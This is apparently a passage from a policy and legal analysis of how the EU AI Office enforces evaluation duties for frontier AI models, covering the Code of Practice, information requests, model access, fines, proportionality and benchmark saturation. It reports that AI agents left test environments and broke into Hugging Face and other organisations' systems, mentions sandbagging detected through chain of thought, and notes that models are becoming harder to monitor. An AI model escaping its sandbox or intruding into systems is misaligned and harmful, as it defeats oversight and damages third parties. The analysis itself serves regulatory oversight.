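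Anthropic's decision on automated AI research relied even more on judgement. The company concluded that Opus 4.7 was below its threshold because progress in AI capabilities hadn't sped up enough and because the model didn't seem close to replacing its senior researchers. The second finding came from its responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the framework, who drew on staff experience with the model. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but didn't base the decision on them. That may be sensible, because a model can pass short tests and still do poorly at everyday research work. However, outsiders can't reproduce the officer's judgement to check it.

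### What the public cannot see

The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. Under Article 55(3), what providers submit is covered by the Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets among other things. The public gets at most summaries of the Model Reports. Anyone in the EU can request Commission documents, but the law on access has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, so a request is unlikely to produce a full Model Report.

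This makes gaps in the system cards hard to interpret. OpenAI has signed the Code, which obliges it to assess harmful manipulation, but the Future of Life Institute found no such assessment in the card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have sent one to the AI Office, skipped the work, or treated the model as similarly safe to an earlier one, which it would still have to explain to the Office. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, so a test missing from a system card is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a breach.

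Outside testers can't fully make up for this. OpenAI must approve pre-release results before testers publish them, and it has the final say on what its system cards include. Testers don't need permission to publish later tests of the released model. Google writes its own summary of what testers found. Anthropic's testers may publish after the company has reviewed their work and possibly removed parts of it. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. As a result, the public may not learn how critical an outside evaluation was.

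California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires more openness in this respect than the Code does. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent of any third party's involvement. Some of what Europeans can read about these evaluations is probably public because of this law.

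### Did the Code change practice or write it down?

There is good evidence that the Code mostly recorded what leading developers were already doing. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling and colleagues compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, so few of the drafters' ideas can have been new to the industry. A relevant passage doesn't show that a company met the whole measure or did what it promised, and the final text differs from the draft.

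Companies probably influenced legislators too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries like nuclear power and aviation, notes that legislation uses the companies' frameworks as a source. Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro also support this account. Its outside testers tested a preview version from May 2025, two months before the Code was finished, and already had access with the safety filters off.

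Practice has changed since then, but it is hard to attribute the change to the Code. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code made assessing it compulsory for signatories, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Google has also begun to name its outside testers. Disclosure improved most at Meta, which disclosed nothing about elicitation for Llama 4 and a great deal for Muse Spark. Meta rejected the Code, so a better explanation is some mixture of the Act itself, California's law and the newer model's greater abilities.

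The Future of Life Institute's comparisons with the Code don't show why companies adopted their practices either, because the institute made the matches itself by placing the Code's text beside each company's disclosures. A match shows only that a practice is consistent with the Code. The November 2025 version of METR's template marks which passages come from the Code, which from California's law and which from neither. If developers marked their own frameworks like this, outsiders could see what the Code and California's law had each changed.

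Some practices have weakened. Anthropic ran controlled trials to measure how much Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with biological tasks, but didn't for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's system cards haven't mentioned a randomised trial of this kind since GPT-5. The Code lists such trials only as one possible method, so dropping them isn't a breach. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits, in some cases because competitors might not pause. The Code didn't prevent this, because developers can revise their frameworks.

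The claim that the Code recorded existing practice is fairly accurate for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the public evidence, it is wrong for Mistral and xAI, because the Code calls for much more than either has disclosed. These two companies are therefore the better test of whether the Code can change behaviour. The 2026 index came too early to settle that question, because its evidence ends two months before the Commission could fine anyone.

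## How the AI Office checks evaluations and how much it may demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to check what developers report in their system cards by questioning the developers and testing their models. The Commission can then order changes or impose fines. Each power has its own conditions, and proportionality, a general principle of EU law, limits them all.

### Requests for information

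According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else "necessary" to assess compliance. For an evaluation, that could include logs of test runs the provider left out of its report. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

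The Scientific Panel must ask the Commission to question a company on its behalf, and it must explain why it needs the information for its own work.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. It may also do so before it asks for access to a model or requests corrective measures.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used this power in August 2026, when it wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that it had asked about ten developers of the most advanced models about safety and about 20 companies about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models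 after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date must be wrong, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. The mistake may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post from the weekend of 29 August, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but doesn't appear to have published the day it sent them. The date of 24 August therefore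 depends on Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and who was well placed to know.

Mätzler also reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which raised the question of whether companies had to answer. Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers incorrectly. According to Mondaq, the AI Act similarly distinguishes between simple and formal requests for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But Article 91, which covers models, doesn't. Under its official text, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing.

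The August requests were therefore binding, whatever their title. Virkkunen had said beforehand that requests "will become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A company that didn't reply could still try to avoid a fine by arguing that the title had misled it, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches.

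The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should be done. Virkkunen said that assessing these models now takes great expertise and enough time. The guidance doesn't seem to be public. It isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it can tell what the AI Office is likely to ask for next. The Code leaves the choice of evaluator and much of the evaluator's work to the developer, so the AI Office has begun to narrow that choice through its letters to companies. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has also invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators.

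In November, Virkkunen went further and said the Act requires the use of external experts, as quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's text doesn't support this, since the firm requirement is only in the Code. She may have been simplifying for reporters. If the Commission does take this position, a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as DeepSeek, would have good grounds to challenge it in court.

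### The incidents and the follow-up questions

The requests came after models had attacked real computer systems while their developers were evaluating them, so the evaluations themselves had caused harm. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission.

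The AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents at all, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

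One could object that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission could reply that its guidelines treat everything from the start of pre-training onward as part of one lifecycle. It could also point out that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The objection would be stronger for a model that was never released.

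All the companies had replied by early November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November, while the AI Office was still analysing the replies, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press.

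The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This also affects evaluations, because testers often read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is deliberately underperforming. They would lose much of that evidence if the chain of thought no longer reflected how the model reached its answer.

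Virkkunen has said formal investigations are possible. No evaluation by the AI Office, corrective measure or fine appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### The Commission's own evaluations

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. It may check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert, without sending the provider questions first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, but the Board can't stop the evaluation.

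The AI Office could ask the invented developer whose model solved 22 of 100 hacking tasks in one-hour runs whether longer runs would produce a higher score. If the developer said it didn't know, the AI Office would have a good reason to run the test itself.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026 with the support of the Member States' committee. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

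To get access to a model, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It may set minimum requirements for how fast the model responds and how many queries it can handle. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it may include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

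The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, the provider could see the tasks and train its next model on them.

The AI Office can inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises directly, as Mondaq explains, but Article 92 gives it no such power for models. If a provider refuses access to a model, the Commission can fine the provider but can't send officials to obtain the model.

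The Commission can have independent experts run the tests. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it assesses their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with a provider in the 12 months before the evaluation. The developer may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

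It may be hard to find experts without such ties, because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained much of it by working for developers. Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI, Google and Meta, and its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn sits on the Scientific Panel. A recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out. Earlier work for the Commission also counts as a factor, so even an expert who had tested models only for the regulator would have a relevant tie.

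The AI Office has few staff to check evaluations. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in total, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. To compensate for the shortage, the AI Office has put technical assistance on AI safety out to tender, including one part for evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports. The AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, has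 researched how to verify and control AI systems and supports the office's work on testing.

### Corrective measures

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.

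The Commission's power to order compliance doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. Read literally, the law lets the Commission order a company to correct its technical documentation but not to repeat a poor evaluation. The omission may be a drafting error, since the preamble to the 2026 amending law also seems to confuse Articles 54 and 55. If it isn't, the Commission can still respond to a poor evaluation by testing the model itself and demanding safeguards if the results are alarming, or by fining the company for breaching Article 55. The threat of a fine would probably persuade most companies to repeat the evaluation.

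During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk, according to ai-act-law.eu. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. The developer in the invented example might offer to add its extra safeguards and rerun the hacking tasks for eight hours each. Both sides would avoid a dispute, but there would be no official decision explaining what was wrong with the one-hour test.

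In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs evidence of a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power. In response, the Commission could cite the *Camera Care* case of 1980, in which the Court of Justice held that it could order interim measures in competition cases even though the procedural regulation for those cases didn't mention them.

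Article 94 also gives providers the procedural safeguards of the EU's market surveillance law. The Commission must therefore give exact reasons for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow at least ten working days for a response.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

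A provider risks a fine if it breaches the Act, ignores a request for information or answers one incorrectly. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* also lists failing to comply with a measure under Article 93 and refusing access for an evaluation. A provider could therefore be fined for not letting the AI Office check its tests, even if the tests were excellent.

When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. It must also take account of commitments made under Article 93 or a code of practice. Signing the Code can therefore reduce a fine, although a signatory that broke its commitments would probably get little credit for them.

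Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. Once it has these findings, the provider can ask to see the file. This access is important in a dispute about testing, because a provider can't show that the AI Office ran a test badly without seeing how the office ran it. The Commission may restrict the most sensitive documents to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, and the AI Office might claim that some of its working notes on a test are internal.

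The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the end of the infringement if it was a continuing one. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it. The Commission could therefore still fine a developer for a careless test long after the developer replaced the model.

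### How much the Commission may demand

Proportionality, a principle of EU law that binds the Commission whenever it uses its powers, limits how expensive or intrusive an evaluation may be. The Act itself sets no such limit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed application of the principle to AI testing. It appeared in *Science* in February 2026, after a series of AI Office workshops. Several of the authors work at the AI Office, and others are from research organisations and testing companies. One discloses a stake in Irregular, which has tested models for OpenAI. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so their proposals don't bind the Commission.

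Under the principle, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues call an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. They judge this by four criteria:

- **Realistic:** the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and messy computer systems.
- **Sensitive:** the test can detect meaningful changes in ability. A test that every model passes can't, and neither can one that every model fails.
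- **Specific:** the test measures abilities that matter for the harm under assessment.
- **Rigorous:** the test follows the science of measurement, so that its results are valid and reliable.

An evaluation is necessary if no other test would reveal at least as much with less burden. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the company's business. The implementing regulation generally allows the AI Office to demand a copy of a model's weights, but doing so would be disproportionate if the Office could learn the same thing through ordinary API access to a version of the model without refusals.

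Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. This depends on how dangerous the model may be, how certain that estimate is, how large the provider is, and whether the provider caused its own difficulty. A company that scheduled only five days for testing before a launch has a weak case for objecting that a proper test takes four weeks.

### An example: three tests of hacking ability

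Mougan and colleagues illustrate the principle with the risk that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests.

| Test | What the model does | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploits flaws that researchers planted, with the relevant code supplied | Failure suggests low risk, but success is only a weak sign of danger | Lowest: self-contained and cheap to run |
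| BountyBench | Works through a wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to those of security experts | Where the model fails and how its ability grows | Higher: several systems to set up and more computing |
| CyberGym | Finds and exploits flaws in a larger and more varied set of software | The most realistic and statistically reliable picture | Highest, mainly because of computing costs |

None of the three covers every kind of attack, but each can be suitable for this scenario. Each can also be necessary, because neither of the other two can match its combination of information and burden. The choice between them therefore depends on balance.

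They suggest that a regulator could start with the cheapest test, HonestCyberEval. If a model clearly fails even though the test gives it the relevant code, it is unlikely to succeed against real software, and testing can stop. If the model passes, or if other evidence suggests a higher risk, the regulator could require BountyBench and then CyberGym, until the testers are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, supports continuing until then.

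CyberGym's advantage comes partly from its number of tasks. If a model succeeds in 20% of 40 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, it is about 2.5 points. If a developer's threshold is 25%, only the larger test would show with any confidence that the model is below it.

The stepwise approach can mislead because a model can fail an easy test for reasons unrelated to its ability, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the benchmark study by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Even the easy test therefore needs competent elicitation before anyone can take a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

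The approach also saves little for the most capable models, because they already do so well on simple hacking puzzles that a screening test would reveal almost nothing. Some developers already report CyberGym scores, and they would struggle to argue that a test they run voluntarily is an excessive burden.

The invented developer's case is similar. Its one-hour test was a first check that took little computing, and a score of 22 out of 100 is far from a clear failure at the tasks. A demand to rerun them for eight hours would very likely be proportionate. The longer test might take up to eight times the computing, but the university's code is available and a doubled score would exceed the company's own threshold. A demand to fine-tune the model for hacking and let it run for a week would be harder to justify, unless the scores were still rising after eight hours.

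Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody has a settled method for such comparisons. One test may reveal more about a model's persistence and another more about the kinds of flaw it can find, and there is no common unit for adding these up. Researchers still have to establish how much information makes a test suitable, when two tests count as equally effective, and how to make good tests cheaper or less intrusive. Until then, the choice requires what they call a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Officials make that judgement first, and a court may review it later.

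### How a court would review the choice

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all decisions that the Commission takes under the Act. A company normally has two months to bring a case in the General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Commission's decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The company can challenge a binding demand for access, a corrective measure or a fine, but probably not unfavourable test results on their own, because they are only a step towards a decision.

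EU courts would decide for themselves what "state of the art" means in Article 55, because that is a question of law. Whether a particular test met that standard is a complex technical question, and the courts usually give the Commission wide discretion on such questions. They check that the Commission followed the procedure, got the facts right and made no manifest error, but they don't choose the best benchmark.

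Mougan and colleagues cite three judgments on this discretion. *Gauweiler* (2015) and *Weiss* (2018) concerned bond purchases by the European Central Bank, and in both the Court of Justice looked for a manifest error and found none. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow *Weiss* in 2020 because it considered the Court of Justice's review of proportionality far too lenient.

The older case they cite, *Technische Universität München* (1991), is more encouraging for companies. A university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty, and the Commission refused because it thought a European manufacturer made an equivalent one. The Court accepted that the Commission needed discretion in technical matters, and for that reason required it to examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Court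 declared the decision invalid because the Commission had not heard the university and had relied on experts who lacked the necessary technical knowledge.

The AI Office's shortage of staff is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one. If the AI Office overruled a developer's hacking test without staff who understood such tests, a court could annul the decision even if it was right.

In a later case, *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice said judges must check that complex evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant, and that it supports the conclusion. If the AI Office scored 44 on the invented developer's tasks and demanded extra safeguards, the judges would check whether it had really obtained that score, whether it had considered the company's explanation, and whether the result supported a serious concern about systemic risk. They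 wouldn't ask whether eight hours was the ideal time limit.

The Commission can act before harm happens. In *Pfizer* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists hadn't proved that the practice endangered people. But the judges required a scientific assessment and ruled that a purely hypothetical risk couldn't justify action. A test result with a documented method could meet that requirement, unlike a general fear of powerful AI.

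The courts have more power over fines. The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on its own view of the right amount. It would still review the technical findings behind the fine in the usual way.

### Early use of the powers or more dialogue

The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify it after August 2026. It reserves its formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. Dialogue suits a small office because engineers can explain a test in an afternoon, while a formal exchange might take months. Companies are also more candid when a mistake won't immediately lead to a fine. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

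SaferAI, a research organisation, and other groups urged the Commission in July to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, without neglecting dangers that hadn't yet produced a visible warning. Uuk summarises a similar open letter that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent in November to the EU's national leaders in the European Council. The three groups want the Commission to back its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim.

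Providers worry about the burden. CCIA Europe had already called external assessments burdensome while the experts were drafting the Code, and Mätzler warns that the August requests were "not as simple as the title may suggest". Testing a frontier model properly takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing, and demanding the weights adds a security risk because every additional copy could leak. The EU also faces political pressure. In July, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. But the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted a firmer response and complained that Europe had stayed silent about the attack on Hugging Face.

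The first three months of enforcement ended in early November 2026, and the first six will end in early February 2027. So far, the Commission has used only its power to ask questions. That was a sensible start, because the AI Office needs answers before it can show that information is insufficient. But dialogue works only if companies know what their models do and disclose it. More questions can't solve the problem when companies don't know what their own agents are doing, which Virkkunen has said sometimes happens.

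There is therefore a strong case for the AI Office to run at least one early evaluation. It could pick one model and one risk, such as hacking, and repeat the developer's test with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities. This would be far less of a burden than reviewing every provider, and it would show whether the AI Office can carry out such evaluations. Other developers would learn from it only if the Commission published the method, which Article 92 doesn't require.

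## How the specification is kept up to date

Tests of frontier models stop being useful within a year or two, so any method the AI Office used for a first evaluation would soon need replacing. This doesn't require amending the Act. Delegated acts wouldn't help much, since they change which models the law covers, not how developers test them, and a harmonised standard on evaluation is years away. There are four quicker routes.

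| Route | Who starts it | Who must agree | How long it takes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Code | The AI Office | The Commission, after an opinion from the AI Board; each provider then decides whether to sign | Over nine months to draft the first version, and three weeks to assess it | Drafts and the final text, if the AI Office repeats the 2025 procedure |
| Guidance | The AI Office | Nobody outside the Commission, though formal guidelines must involve the AI Board | A few months | Most of it |
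| Signatories' forum | The AI Office, as chair, with the signatories | Nobody formally, since the forum can't change the Code | Depends on the meetings | Short accounts of meetings |
| Developer's own framework | The developer | Nobody | As little as the developer likes; the AI Office receives the new version within five business days | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

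### How long a test lasts

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate strong models.

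The two scores come from different versions of FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction can't explain much of the rise, though. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems.

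SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, lasted about 18 months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, after an audit that The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores.

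METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level.

None of these tests directly measures a risk that the Code specifies, but hacking tests also become outdated, as GPT-5.5's results on hacking puzzles show. Because the Code requires the "state of the art" and names no test, a developer has to drop an outdated test even if the Code's text hasn't changed. But the Code provides no way to establish when a test is outdated. For FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, the organisations that had published the tests announced that they were outdated, and one of those organisations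 was a developer that competes on such scores.

### What a saturated test can still show

Suppose the invented developer's next model solves 97 of the 100 hacking tasks. That is above the developer's threshold of 40, so the extra safeguards are due, but the score doesn't show how far the model's abilities exceed the threshold. A model that can only just solve the hardest task and one that could do far worse damage than any of the tasks requires could both score 97.

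A saturated test can therefore still be evidence of danger if the model hadn't seen the answers in training, but it is useless as evidence that a frontier model is safe. It may still be informative about small or old models that get low scores.

Saturation also makes some of the Code's rules harder to apply. The Code requires developers to define a risk tier that their model has not reached, but if the model solves 97 of 100 tasks, that test leaves almost no room for one. The developer could instead define the tier by a 40-hour time horizon, but METR's tasks couldn't show whether the model had reached it.

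The exception from outside testing also becomes easier to abuse, because it depends partly on the new model scoring no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks. If both score 97, that condition seems to hold, even if the new model is much better at tasks the benchmark doesn't contain. The developer would still have to meet the other conditions, and the AI Office could object that a saturated benchmark is no longer relevant, but only if it noticed the problem.

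### Reviewing the Code

Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards, but sets no interval. The law firm BCLP reports that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The benchmarks FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified both lasted less than two years.

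The article doesn't specify who drafts a revision or how. The 2025 adequacy assessment covered the text as it then stood, so a substantially revised Code would presumably need a new assessment. That step can be quick. The Commission published its opinion on the code for AI-generated content four weeks after the code came out, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*. Existing signatories would probably have to accept the new text too, since they signed the old one. That gives them some leverage, because a company that disliked a stricter evaluation rule could threaten to leave.

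The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Safety and Security Chapter foresaw that it would age. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code in July 2025. They wanted:

- regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders but not necessarily in as much depth as the original nine months of drafting
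- emergency updates that could take effect immediately, in very rare and exceptional cases
- continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply in light of new developments

They also asked for a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow advances in frontier AI and consider what they meant for the Office's work. Such a unit would be well placed to notice when a test stops working.

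The two-year interval matches the chairs' suggestion, and the AI Office has started to issue guidance. No procedure for emergency updates seems to exist, and one would be hard to create under Article 56, because a code is voluntary and an update that took effect immediately would bind signatories to rules they hadn't seen.

No review of the Code appears to have begun by early December 2026. In September 2026, the European Commission's page on the Code still had the July 2025 text and didn't mention a review. Drafting the first Code took just over nine months from the opening plenary. At that pace, a revision would have had to start around the end of September 2026 to be ready by July 2027. A lighter review, as the chairs suggested, could still be finished by then, or the AI Office could treat the two years as a deadline for starting a review.

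### Guidance from the AI Office

The Code gives AI Office guidance more force than it would otherwise have, because signatories recognise in the Chapter's preamble that they must interpret the Chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The AI Office can therefore change what signatories are expected to do without amending the Code, as long as its new reading fits the text, though courts can still disagree with that reading.

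The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, shows how the specification might be kept up to date. It examines Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who is responsible for systemic risk and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report interprets the commitment much as a lawyer would a statute, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. Its legal weight is uncertain because it is presented as legal research rather than official guidelines. Still, a signatory whose safety team couldn't get computing time for its tests would now find it harder to claim that the commitment was vague.

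At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that the AI Office published its report on the workshop on 21 October. The participants suggested clarifications and criteria for financial and management independence, and some raised concerns. The AI Office had chosen organisations partly for their experience of evaluating general-purpose AI models, so some participants may later be scored under the system they commented on.

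Developers would still choose their own evaluators, but few would want to defend choosing one with a low score. The AI Office describes the report as its current views, which may change as the field develops. The report is therefore easy to keep up to date but risky to rely on, because a developer could hire an evaluator that met the criteria and find months later that the criteria had changed.

The same page also cites Article 55(1)(b) of the Act as the basis for involving outside evaluators, though that provision covers assessing and mitigating systemic risks and doesn't mention outsiders. The citation suggests Virkkunen may have been giving the Commission's considered position when she said in November that the Act requires external experts. If so, the AI Office is using guidance to treat a commitment from a voluntary code as a requirement of the Act, which would apply even to companies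 that refused to sign the code.

The next workshop, in January 2027, will cover "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission has asked experts for proposals and will use them to choose participants. Its questions include whether evaluators should see training data and internal incident records, what they may publish, and whether a regulator should grade them. The AI Office wants to determine the state of the art for such evaluations. If the workshop's report takes 14 weeks again, it will appear in April or May 2027, before the first review of the Code is due.

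### What signatories and developers can change themselves

The Signatory Taskforce is the signatories' forum, and its rules of procedure and list of members are public. The July 2026 meeting that discussed marginal-risk clauses also covered how information about how people use a model could complement pre-release evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

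Such discussions can spread a better method faster than a new text could, because the people who run the tests talk directly with the regulator. They can also make a poor method harder to change. If the rivals in the earlier hacking example all told the forum that they stop their tests after an hour, and the AI Office raised no objection, the Office would find it awkward to call that limit inadequate later. University researchers, testing organisations and Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, would have had no part in the discussion.

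Developers can make updates fastest, because they can change their own frameworks without permission. The Code requires each signatory to assess whether its framework is still adequate at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market. The signatory must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works, for instance after a serious incident or a material change in what its models can do. The assessment covers the next 12 months and must include any occasions when the company didn't follow its own framework.

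Each framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. If a developer expects a model to reach its next risk tier for hacking in eight months, it has roughly eight months to build a test that can detect that level of ability, and the AI Office knows this too. But a company that can revise its own framework can also loosen its thresholds, and outsiders may never see the changelog that explains why.

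### The case of AI agents

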